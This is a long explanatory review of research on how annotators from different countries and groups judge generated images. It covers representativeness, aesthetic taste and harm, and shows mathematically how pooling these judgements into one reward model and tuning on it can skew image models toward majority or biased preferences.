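The answers to a follow-up survey fit this pattern. One respondent in Southeast Asia looked for places that were "classy or elegant" when deciding whether a background was European. Another associated Africa with undeveloped houses and basic tools. Some annotators looked images up on Google, so their answers partly reflected what they found online. But only 23 people replied, and respondents in all three regions sometimes relied on stereotypes.

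The finding about stereotypes is less firm than readers might assume from the number of annotations. It rests on examples of disagreement and on the survey, because the researchers did not label every image as stereotyped or not and count the votes. The finding is still plausible, because recognising a stereotype depends on local knowledge. Someone in Bangkok knows that local shops sell plain bags, while someone in Bucharest may have to guess from films and holiday pictures. But the regions were so large that in-region annotators could lack this knowledge too. An annotator in Cairo counted as in-region for a picture meant to show any part of Africa, including places they might know no better than the annotator in Bucharest.

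Region-CLIPScore, an automatic score, had the same weakness as the out-of-region annotators. It uses CLIP to measure how closely an image matches text that names a region. Its scores were 2 to 5 points higher for generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia, which tended to be strongly stereotyped, than for generated images of Europe or real photographs. A developer who used this score to make a model's images of Africa look more like the region would probably make them more stereotyped. Hall and colleagues advise avoiding the score, or at least using it cautiously.

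### Recognising objects and comparing them

Annotators in different regions mostly agreed about whether an object was in the picture. But annotators in Southeast Asia rejected some generated pictures of a "storefront in Southeast Asia" that the others accepted, and annotators in Africa did the same with cooking pots. Annotators even rejected some real photos of cooking pots that people in their own region had taken for GeoDE.

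The quality checks probably made agreement look higher than it was. Hall and colleagues discarded the work of annotators who identified fewer than 90% of the objects in GeoDE's photographs. They wanted to exclude people who had misunderstood the task, but the rule could also exclude people with different ideas of what counts as a cooking pot, for example.

Location made little difference to judgements of similarity. Annotators in three regions chose which of two images was more similar to a reference image, and the researchers used three models to measure how close each image was to the reference. Annotators almost always chose the closer image when it was much closer, but when the distances were nearly equal they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing. In all three regions, CLIP and a newer model, DINOv2, predicted the choices better than an older model did.

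People agreed less about which image was more appealing. They usually agreed when one image was clearly poor, but less often when both were good. Agreement was lowest for pictures of Europe. Many annotators preferred new, clean and colourful objects to rusty cars and dull pots. Some chose a picture for its background, even a stereotypical one.

The design cannot show that taste varies by region, because each item has only one annotator per region. If the annotators in Africa and Europe prefer one picture of a dog and the annotator in Southeast Asia prefers the other, the disagreement could reflect a regional difference or just that annotator's personal taste.

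Averaging over thousands of items cancels out some individual quirks. But each region had only about 20 annotators, some of whom completed fewer than ten items and others hundreds, so a regional average could depend heavily on a few very active annotators. Hall and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend using several annotators per region.

### Do countries share a taste in images?

Psychologists have compared visual taste across countries with larger samples, though rarely with AI in mind. In *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures*, Lee, Van Geert and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,835 people living in the country of their birth, across ten countries including Japan, Nigeria, Mexico and Germany. Separate groups rated how pleasant they found rectangles, curved lines, pairs of colours or musical sounds.

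The researchers then compared each country's average ratings with every other country's. The average rank correlation was 0.84 for rectangles, 0.77 for curves and 0.84 for pairs of colours. People everywhere tended to like squares and bluish colours, and they preferred wide rectangles to tall ones. Straight lines, however, were popular only in Japan and were the least popular lines in France. Countries also agreed much less about how far apart the two hues in a pair should be, with a correlation of 0.46. Where countries disagreed, ratings within countries were also less consistent, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

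These are national averages, so the high correlations do not mean that a person in Lagos and one in Berlin will usually like the same things. Rectangles also have much less cultural meaning than a wedding dress or a family dinner.

*Quantifying Visual Preferences Around the World* (Reinecke and Gajos, 2014) used more complex images. Almost 40,000 volunteers saw website screenshots for half a second each and rated their appeal from 1 to 9. The researchers scored the full set of 430 screenshots for colourfulness and visual complexity, and estimated the level of colourfulness people liked best in each country with enough data. On a scale of 1 to 9, this level was between 3.6 and 4.4 in countries such as Finland, Russia, France and Germany, 6.1 in the United States and 7.6 in Macedonia.

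These differences between averages are large, but they are a poor guide to any one person's taste. A statistical model based on each screenshot's colourfulness and complexity and the viewer's country, age, gender and education explained only 7% of the variation in ratings. It explained 47% when it also allowed for differences between individual websites and viewers. People with a doctorate preferred a lower colourfulness (5.0) than people who had not reached high school (6.9), so two national samples could appear to have different tastes because one contained more graduates.

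### Paintings, landscapes and faces

People in different countries can agree on most of what makes a picture beautiful but disagree about one important feature. In *Cross-cultural comparison of beauty judgments in visual art*, Mikuni, Spee and colleagues (2024) asked 102 Japanese-speaking students in Tokyo and 83 German-speaking students in Vienna to rate the same 54 Western paintings for beauty and 17 other attributes. They then used a machine-learning model to find which attributes predicted beauty. Harmony, variety of colour, positive feeling and complexity mattered in both groups, but the Japanese speakers found simpler paintings more beautiful, while the German speakers preferred complex ones. The Tokyo students took part online on their own laptops and the Vienna students in a laboratory, which may have affected the results a little.

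A reward model trained only on the Vienna students' judgements might have given higher scores to busier pictures. Adding judgements from the same number of Tokyo students could have produced a model whose scores did not depend on complexity, which would not represent either group well.

People do not always prefer their own culture's art. *The role of expertise and culture in visual art appreciation* (2022) found that Indian and Western participants favoured their own culture in the performing arts but not in paintings. Both groups preferred representational paintings to abstract ones. *Aesthetic Preferences for Eastern and Western Traditional Visual Art* (2016) found that Chinese and Western viewers differed in how much they liked each tradition's use of perspective, but both rated landscapes above pictures of people.

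Generalising from students can be misleading, as a study of landscapes shows. According to several theories in environmental psychology, people everywhere innately prefer fairly open landscapes, such as grassland with clusters of trees. Hägerhäll, Ode Sang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Humans Really Prefer Semi-open Natural Landscapes?* with nine computer images they made of one landscape, combining three levels of hilliness with three of vegetation. They showed the images in pairs to two groups of Swedish students and to members of five indigenous communities in Malaysia, Suriname, Timor and Colombia.

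Only the Swedish students of landscape architecture showed a significant preference for half-open landscapes. All five indigenous communities preferred the densest vegetation. Each group had only 15 to 25 people. The question was where they would like to live, so someone might choose a forest for food or shade, whether or not they find it beautiful. Even so, the landscape architecture students would have been a poor guide to what the other groups wanted.

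Agreement is much stronger for faces. Kočnar, Saribay and Kleisner (2019), in *Perceived attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures*, showed 120 photographs of Czech people to raters in ten countries, including Brazil, India, Cameroon and Namibia. Raters generally preferred faces closer to the average shape and more feminine, for both men and women. *Congruence in European and Asian perception of Vietnamese facial attractiveness* (2023) found no significant overall difference between the ratings of Czech Europeans and two groups of Vietnamese origin, although an average face shape mattered more to the Czech raters.

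### How much of taste is personal?

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, measured how much tastes differ within a fairly similar group of people. In their study, 95 women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces. The researchers separated the taste the women shared from the taste particular to each woman, which they called private taste. Private taste accounted for 75% of the total for abstract art and 40% for faces.

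These proportions are not unusual. According to *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (2024), studies commonly find that individual differences explain at least half the variation in aesthetic judgements. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* (2024) reports that people tend to agree about faces and natural landscapes but much less about abstract images.

For most kinds of picture, then, a few of someone's earlier choices probably predict their taste better than where they live. National differences can still matter to a developer, because a reward model learns from the combined judgements of many people. A small difference in average taste can influence every image a tuned model makes, even if it barely helps predict one person's next choice. None of these psychology studies used generated images, so we can't tell how large such an effect would be.

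### Judging harm within two countries

Judgements of harm may depend more on a person's background, since a picture that insults one group may not offend another. To study this, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 prompts, each paired with a generated image, with ratings from 637 people. The raters belonged to 30 groups of similar size, defined by two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. Each person judged about 50 pairs on a five-point scale from "Not at all harmful" to "Completely harmful", rating how harmful each pair was to them and, separately, how harmful other people might find it.

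Overall agreement beyond chance was 0.24 out of 1. That is low, but the researchers deliberately chose images that people disagreed about. The pairs came from a public challenge in which participants tried to get harmful images out of text-to-image models. The person who submitted each pair called it unsafe, and five raters trained in safety policy then judged it. All six called the image unsafe in 2,308 of the 5,219 original pairs, but in only 55 of the 1,000 pairs in DIVE. People would presumably agree more about a random sample of a model's outputs.

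The differences between broad groups were real but modest. The probability that a Black rater's score for personal harm was higher than a White rater's was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.55 for a woman compared with a man, and 0.503, almost no difference, for the youngest age group compared with the oldest. The statistic conventionally counts a tie as half, so if the Black and White raters gave the same score 60% of the time, for example, 0.57 would mean that the Black rater gave the higher score 27% of the time and the White rater 13%.

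Average scores show the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black raters scored personal harm at 1.20 on average and White raters at 0.77. Their averages for harm to others were closer, at 1.35 and 1.15. People seem to recognise some of the harm that they don't feel themselves, so the wording of the question affects how large the gap between groups appears.

### Which groups have a view of their own?

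A group can give high scores on average without its members agreeing about which images are harmful. Rastogi and colleagues therefore used the group association index (GAI):

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A value above 1 means a group's members agree with one another more than with outsiders. The table shows some of the results. Gen Z covers ages 18 to 27, Millennials 28 to 43, and Gen X 44 and over.

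| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Gen Z | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black, Millennial | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| White, Gen Z | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| All Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| All women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| All men | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Latinx, Gen X | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

Among the groups tested, only Black raters overall, Black Gen Z raters and Black Millennial raters had values clearly above 1 after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Combining age with ethnicity revealed more than either did alone. Even the most cohesive group had an internal agreement of only 0.33, so one young Black rater's judgements could not reliably represent the others'. Older Latinx raters agreed slightly more with raters outside their group than with one another, but the difference was not significant.

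To see how these differences could matter in practice, Rastogi and colleagues simulated small safety panels. For each image, they drew five random ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then averaged each set. They recorded a disagreement if one average was above the threshold for "unsafe" and the other was below it. They repeated this 100 times and kept only images that produced the same split at least half the time.

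Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels would each flag 24 to 28 that a panel of everyone else would pass. That is about 6% of a set chosen for being contentious. White panels would instead pass 17 images that a panel of everyone else would flag. Panels of women flagged 9 to 14 more images than panels of men in each of the three categories (bias, violence and sexually explicit content). A panel's make-up would therefore change the verdict on a minority of images, but a company that checks millions of images could still miss many that some groups find harmful.

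### Diverse raters in two countries

DIVE's raters all had to live in the United States or the United Kingdom, speak fluent English and have at least a technical or community college education. Its ethnic categories are also broad, since "South Asian" includes Southeast Asian people and "East Asian" includes people from the Middle East. DIVE is good evidence that people within two rich, English-speaking countries judge harm differently, but it cannot show how people in Pakistan or Indonesia would judge the same images.

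Other research has blurred the same distinction. *Cross-Cultural Agreement in Facial Attractiveness Preferences* (2014) points out that a meta-analysis often cited as evidence that people worldwide agree about facial attractiveness based its adult results mostly on comparisons between ethnic groups living in the same country. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of AI judges, chose its ten annotators by cultural affiliation, language and use of a country's social media, none of which establishes where someone lives.

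Even people from the same country can see different harms. *Back to the Communities* (2025) asked people from several countries to evaluate generated images of their own cultures. Among the South Koreans, only the youngest participant found several images demeaning, partly because the images seemed to promote double eyelids as an ideal of beauty. *CulturalFrames* (2025) also found that annotators sometimes notice different problems in the same image or penalise the same problem to different degrees.

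### Judging harm across countries

In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) compared judgements between countries, which DIVE could not do. They collected 300 English memes, each an image with a caption, and had native speakers correct machine translations of the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five people from each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then judged whether each meme was hate speech, and the majority judgement became the country's verdict. The 445 annotators had spent most of their lives in the country they represented and identified only with its culture. Nearly all had to live there too, though the researchers relaxed this rule for India and China when they ran out of recruits.

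Bui and colleagues also included a baseline, which Hall and colleagues lacked. They formed random panels of five from annotators in all the countries and found that two such panels reached the same verdict on 79% of memes, compared with an average of 74% for two national panels. Seven of the ten pairs of countries agreed significantly less often than the random panels did. Agreement was lowest between the United States and India, at 67%, and highest between the United States and Germany, at 78%.

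Country made a difference, but most of the disagreement had other causes. National panels disagreed on 26% of memes and random panels on 21%, so much of what looks like a cultural gap comes from having only five people on a panel. Panel size is harder to use as an explanation for the gap between the United States and India, whose panels disagreed on 33%.

One meme joked about being "just in time" for New Year in Cologne, where women had reported hundreds of sexual offences on New Year's Eve in 2015. Only the German panel considered it hate speech. An annotator who did not know about these events could easily have not understood the joke.

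The researchers asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India to explain why verdicts from the two countries differed. About 85% of the reasons they gave were cultural, such as social norms, sensitivity about minorities, local history and stereotypes that exist in only one country. Another 10% were ambiguity or personal preference, and 5% were language errors. The seven people knew that the verdicts differed by country, which may have encouraged them to look for cultural reasons.

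Agreement also varied with the subject of the meme. National panels agreed on 78% of memes about religion but only 61% of those in the LGBTQ+ category, and the United States and Chinese panels agreed on only 42% of the latter. The LGBTQ+ category covered just one of the study's 15 topics, transgender people, so it probably contained about 20 memes. With so few memes, the exact percentages are very uncertain, but the low agreement is a reason to study the subject further.

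All the memes came from one website and originally had English captions, so people in India and China were judging translated foreign jokes. Memes made in those countries might have produced a different pattern. The study also asked about existing memes, which people may judge differently from images a model generates on request.

### Can a model judge as a particular group would?

If groups judge harm differently, a developer might ask a model to imitate each group instead of recruiting hundreds of people. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Gemma, Google's open model, which could read images and text. They asked it to rate the images in DIVE using three prompts. The first mentioned no group, the second told the model to take the perspective of a particular gender, age group and ethnicity, and the third also included a few example ratings.

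Rastogi and colleagues compared the model's scores with each group's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau was 0.024 without a group and 0.23 with one. Adding examples made almost no difference. Even 0.23 is a weak correlation, and the researchers conclude that the model was poor at simulating human ratings for this task.

The improvement may also have little to do with the groups. As printed in the paper, the prompts that named a group explained which end of the 0-to-4 scale meant harmful, but the prompt without a group did not. Without that explanation, a model could easily produce scores with almost no relation to people's ratings. The correlations also rose by similar amounts for every ethnic category, to between 0.22 and 0.25, as they would if explaining the scale had caused the improvement.

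A fairer test would explain the scale in every prompt and compare the ratings from each imitation with those of all 30 groups. If the model had learned to take a group's perspective, its ratings when imitating a young Black woman should match young Black women's ratings more closely than older White men's. A larger or newer model might pass this test, but a higher average correlation alone would not show that it had.

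Without such instructions, models may already lean towards one country. When Bui and colleagues prompted five 2024 vision-language models in English, the models' verdicts matched those of the American panels best in 42 of 50 combinations of model, meme language and input type. Writing the prompts in another country's language did not remove this preference.

### When one annotator is outvoted

How much an annotator's location matters depends on what they are asked. Suppose one annotator in Accra and two in Europe judge a generated picture of a Ghanaian kitchen, and the annotator in Accra disagrees with the other two. The majority is probably right about whether the picture contains a stove, unless people in Ghana use a kind that the Europeans don't recognise. But the annotator in Accra is a better judge of whether the kitchen looks Ghanaian, although someone from a village in northern Ghana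 might answer differently.

A disagreement about which of two kitchens is more beautiful is most likely personal. Another person in Accra might well side with the Europeans, and detecting a difference in average taste would take many annotators in both places. Disagreements about harm are harder to settle by counting votes. The annotator in Accra may have noticed an insult that the others lacked the background to see, or may just be more easily offended. It's impossible to tell which from the vote alone, so the annotator would have to say what was wrong with the picture.

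## What happens when different groups' judgements are merged into one reward?

If annotators in Accra and Rome compare the same two pictures of a Ghanaian kitchen, the developer normally puts all their choices into one dataset and fits one score per picture, regardless of who made each choice. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likens this to assuming a single user whose preferences match the population's average. Perhaps no real person has those preferences. Tuning can then make the model draw the higher-scoring picture almost every time, even if its lead in the average was modest.

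### Pooling two groups

Suppose that several groups of annotators compare images x and y. Group g supplies a share w_g of the judgements and picks x at a rate of p_g. The pooled choice rate for x is

p = Σ w_g p_g

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model matches this rate when the gap between its two scores is

r(x) − r(y) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose one group supplies 80% of the judgements and picks x 90% of the time, while the other supplies 20% and picks y 90% of the time. Then p = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the gap is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. Separate reward models would have gaps of about 2.2 for the first group and −2.2 for the second. The pooled gap is the same as for a population in which every person picks x 74% of the time.

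Each group is weighted by its share of the judgements rather than its share of the model's users. If the second group supplied only 2% of the judgements, p would rise to 0.88, even if it made up half of the users.

### From a score gap to a picture

If developers tuned a model only to maximise the reward, the ideal result would be a model that produced x every time, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out. The penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this effect. The number β sets its strength, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. The ideal tuned model then follows this rule:

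odds of x after tuning = odds of x before tuning × exp(gap / β)

If the starting model draws x and y equally often, a β of 1 gives odds of about 2.8 to 1, matching the 74:26 split in the annotators' choices. At a β of 0.1, the odds are about 35,000 to 1, so users from the smaller group would almost never see the picture they prefer.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result and report that developers of language models typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. Other mixes of opinion, again starting from equal odds, give these results:

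| Who picks x, and how often | Pooled rate for x | Score gap | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of judgements at 0.9, 20% at 0.1 | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 to 1 for x | 35,000 to 1 for x |
| Same groups, majority of five annotators | 89% | 2.05 | 7.7 to 1 for x | 780 million to 1 for x |
| Same choice rates, equal weights | 50% | 0 | Even | Even |
| 80% of judgements at 0.55, 20% at 0.01 | 44.2% | −0.23 | 1.3 to 1 for y | 10 to 1 for y |

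Real models may not reach such extremes, because the rule describes the end point of perfect training. The usual range for β also comes from text models. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for direct preference optimisation of image models, which multiplies β by further factors, so a β of 0.1 does not mean the same thing for image models as for text models.

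The tuned model also depends on the odds it started with. Suppose a pretrained model draws a European-looking kitchen 99 times for every Ghanaian-looking one, and the annotators split evenly between the two. The reward gap is then zero, so tuning leaves the odds at 99 to 1 for any β. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses how a lopsided starting model can make tuning discard minority opinions, and reports that this happened in experiments with two language models. A balanced group of annotators might therefore fail to correct an imbalance from the training images.

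### Majority votes and discarded disagreement

When several people judge the same pair, developers usually keep only the majority's choice, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of text data. This makes the pooled result more one-sided before any tuning begins. If five annotators drawn at random from the 80/20 pool judge each pair, the chance that at least three pick x is

Σ C(5, k) × 0.74^k × 0.26^(5 − k), for k = 3, 4, 5

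which comes to about 0.89. C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of five. The choices for y made up 26% of the judgements but make up only 11% of the labels, and the score gap nearly doubles.

Keeping every annotator's label may not be enough to prevent this. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models for text produced similar score gaps between two responses whether people agreed or disagreed about which was better, even when the models had trained on all the labels. A reward model can therefore give disputed pairs a larger score gap than the pooling formula predicts.

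Some developers remove contested pairs from the training data. *HPSv3* (2025) is a newer image reward model in the same series as Wu and colleagues' work. For most parts of its dataset, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair. The developers trained only on pairs with an "inter-annotator confidence level" above 95%. To qualify, annotators had to match professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

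A filter that required nine annotators to agree unanimously would keep only about 7% of pairs like the one in the 80/20 example, and x would win nearly all of those. The reward model would still have to score contested kinds of pictures, but it would do so using what it had learned from uncontested ones.

Developers have a good reason to favour majorities, because annotators make mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used text dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. If so, giving extra weight to the majority cancels some of the errors.

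Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to image models. In a pilot experiment, they reversed a random 20% of the choices in Pick-a-Pic and tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the result. Its average score from the ImageReward model fell from 0.16 to 0.00, a loss of about half the gain from tuning. They therefore designed a method that gives less weight to choices that are probably in the minority. It looks for choices that contradict the predictions of several saved versions of the model, or for which those predictions are unstable.

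The method has no information about the annotators, so it cannot distinguish a mistake from a different taste. Zhang and colleagues explicitly include cultural differences among the minority choices they want to suppress. In one of their examples, a Pick-a-Pic user chose between two fantasy illustrations of a girl who used to be a cat, and 18 of the 25 people the researchers asked preferred the image the user had rejected. Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, so this user was probably the only one who knew what the picture was for.

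Randomly reversed choices are also a poor imitation of a cultural minority, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority choices follow different patterns. Unlike random errors, a group's consistent preference for another kind of kitchen is useful information, but it can't be used when each picture gets only a single score.

### Equal weights, and a majority that loses

One possible remedy is to give each group the same weight. In the first example, this makes the pooled rate 0.5 and the gap zero, so tuning leaves the starting odds unchanged. If those odds were even, each group would see its favourite picture half the time, although it picks that picture 90% of the time. The gap would also be zero if nobody cared which picture they got, so the reward model does not distinguish between the two situations.

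*PAL* (2024) shows that a single reward model can predict choices much less accurately when groups have different preferences. The researchers added colour filters to images from Pick-a-Pic to simulate groups of users with different colour preferences. In one version of the test, an ordinary reward model predicted 75.4% of choices correctly, while a model that allowed for different groups predicted 95.2%. Because the researchers built the disagreement into the data, the result shows what can happen when groups differ sharply, not how much real groups of annotators differ.

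A merged reward can go against the larger group's preference. Suppose people choose between images x and y. If 80% of the judgements come from a group that picks x 55% of the time, and 20% from a group that picks x 1% of the time, the pooled rate for x is 44.2%, so y gets the higher score even though the larger group leans towards x.

This may be a good outcome, for example if x contains an insult that only the smaller group recognises and the larger group hardly minds which picture it gets. But strength of feeling affects the result only through how consistently people choose. Someone deeply insulted by x and someone who finds it slightly dull will produce identical records if both pick y every time.

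*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the consistency of a person's attitude is a useful sign of how strong their preference is, and that many recorded judgements express no real preference. But consistency can have other causes. An annotator who followed ImageReward's rule about noodles would always mark down pictures of people eating them by hand, even without feeling strongly about it. A rate of 0.55 could come from people who are each nearly indifferent, or from a group split into two firmly opposed camps. Asking the same people to judge the same pair again would distinguish the two.

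### Three options and the Borda count

With more than two options, the result also depends on what else the annotators compare. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity. They proved that under hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options by Borda count, a long-established voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

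Suppose 60% of annotators rank three pictures of a family dinner A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. When comparing two pictures, each annotator always chooses the one they rank higher.

| Picture | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Picture A would win a direct vote against either of the others, but B has the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices gives scores of about 0.30 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The reward model would therefore predict that 58% of people choose B over A, when only 40% do.

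Picture B could be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But it wins only because the developer included C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40. Whoever chooses the candidate pictures therefore has some control over the winner. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found a separate problem with text, where candidates can be too alike to reveal people's differences.

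Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that the Borda count can reward dishonesty. If A's supporters pretended to rank C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win. A paid annotator has little reason to do this, but an organised group on a public voting site might have one.

The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each option any score. Real datasets don't meet all these assumptions, so the Borda count only approximates what happens in practice. Pick-a-Pic, for example, kept each winning image on screen and replaced the loser, so popular images faced more opponents.

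Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always rank options by their average benefit to users from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. Suppose that mentioning the grant takes 1 point of benefit from each well-off user and gives each poorer student 20. If 80% of users are well off, the average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points, yet answers that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons. The comparison results would be the same if the poorer students gained only 1 point each.

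Pooling works well when differences between people behave like the same random noise for every option, because the reward model then ranks the options by average benefit. Cultural differences probably don't behave like that, because they concern particular dishes, clothes and gestures. Giving more weight to intense preferences would have its own risks, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

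*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the overall loss by dividing the average benefit of the best possible model by that of the tuned one. A ratio of 2 would mean that users get half the average benefit they could have had.

### Evidence from language models

The mathematics shows what pooling would do to an ideal model. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) studied real models in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, comparing language models before and after developers turned them into chatbots. The models handled only text and are now out of date.

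The researchers used 245 survey questions on social and political issues that people in seven countries had answered. They measured how closely each model's answers matched each country's, then subtracted the other country's figure from that of the United States. For Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the US lead in percentage points was as follows:

| Compared with | Before tuning | After tuning |
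|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chatbots showed similar trends. Before tuning, all the models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and after tuning they agreed more with Americans. The models also agreed more with Americans than with Germans or Australians, and tuning did not significantly change those gaps.

The study cannot establish that this happened because American annotators outvoted everyone else, although it looks that way. Only one of the four chatbots, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human preferences, and Meta has not released that data. The other three learned from the ratings of GPT-4, an AI judge. Developers also fine-tuned each model on example answers before using preference data, and the comparison covers both steps. In a separate test, the models guessed a secret word from conversations between American,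 Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. Tuning widened the gap in accuracy between the dialects from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points, and most of the change came from fine-tuning on the example answers.

Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model used to tune Starling, one of the chatbots. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions of 21 countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. However, the tuned chatbot's own ranking stayed close to that of the model it started from and had little in common with the reward model's.

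Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that the tuning prompts do not cover. The same could be true of images. If no tuning prompt asks for a Ghanaian kitchen, the annotators' pooled opinion of such kitchens may hardly matter. But a general drift in style, like the one towards photorealism that Ban and colleagues found, could still affect images of these kitchens.

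Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, also studied reward models for text. The models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and steering them towards a group's preferences with prompts was not enough to fix this.

### Evidence from image and video models

For images, the best evidence that annotators' choices carry through to a model's output concerns gender. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect from preference datasets through reward models to a video generator. Its prompts described a person of a stated ethnicity doing one of 42 everyday activities, such as baking, but did not specify the person's gender.

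In HPD v2, annotators tended to choose pictures of men over pictures of women for 18 of the 26 activities with enough data. In Pick-a-Pic, annotators tended to choose women for 11 of 18 activities, which could easily be chance. Before tuning, about 90% of the people in the generated videos were men. Tuning with a reward model trained on HPD v2 raised this to about 96%, and tuning with PickScore lowered it to about 69%.

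The directions of the effects fit the theory, but their sizes do not. On test images, the HPD v2 model favoured men by 0.60 standard deviations and PickScore favoured women by only 0.12, yet PickScore had the larger effect on the odds of seeing a man. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and images, so the annotators' choices may not fully explain the contrast.

Cai and colleagues then ran a more controlled experiment. They built two datasets from the same 2.94 million pairs of images, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. One dataset always labelled the image of the man as preferred, and the other always labelled the image of the woman as preferred. After a video model was tuned with the resulting reward models, about 98% of the people in its videos were men in the first case and 65% were men in the second. Only the labels in these pairs differed,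 so they caused the difference.

This shows that preference labels can change who appears in a model's output. It does not test the pooling formula, because the labels within each dataset were unanimous. The study's results on ethnicity are much less useful, because several scores are below the minimum that the paper's own definition allows and it is unclear what they measure.

In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned the image model Stable Diffusion XL on the judgements of people from one city, Montreal. They worked with 30 community organisations there, and 18 participants compared generated pictures of public spaces on criteria such as safety, comfort and inclusivity. In 2,200 new comparisons, participants preferred the tuned model in 32% and the original in 14%, and were neutral in about half.

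The neutral half may partly result from merging different criteria. When a participant preferred one image for safety and comfort but the other for inclusivity, the researchers recorded only the two-to-one result. This majority vote combined one person's opinions, so the study does not show what happens when people from different groups disagree.

A reward can also change pictures without any tuning of the image model. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) raised each picture's reward by repeatedly adjusting the random noise from which the picture was generated. The prompts did not mention race. After the researchers did this with ImageReward or HPS (the reward model trained on HPD v2), a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures that had originally shown Black people as showing White people.

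Most annotators for ImageReward and HPD v2 probably lived in China or read Chinese, so the drift towards White faces does not simply reflect the annotators' population. The annotators may have preferred pictures of White people, or the image generators of the time may have drawn White people more convincingly. Some of the bias could also come from CLIP, which was fine-tuned to make HPS. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people last. Changing the mix of annotators would not necessarily remove a bias that the reward model inherited from pretraining.

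## Can automatic scorers and AI judges stand in for people from many cultures?

Tuning an image model takes more judgements than people can easily supply. If a developer generates eight pictures for each of 100,000 prompts, people would need more than 2,200 hours to score them all at ten seconds per picture. The reward model in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) takes 0.21 seconds per picture, so one graphics card could score them all in about two days.

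AI judges are also cheap. For *Jury Duty*, researchers collected 187,800 ratings from six AI judges for about $1,700, or less than a cent per rating. They paid their human annotators $20 an hour. Developers also keep making scoring faster. The reward model in *You Only Judge Once* (2026) scores several answers to a question about an image in one pass, and the researchers used its scores to train another model.

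Abdel Magid and colleagues list four ways developers use image reward models: to filter training data, to tune models on their scores, to pick the best of several pictures before a user sees any, and to evaluate the finished model. A developer who uses the same scorer for all four will not notice its bias, because absorbing that bias raises a model's score.

### How a scorer's leaning reaches the next model

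Some of a scorer's leanings come from the people whose judgements trained it. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that AI had made every picture, though half were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real face, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference.

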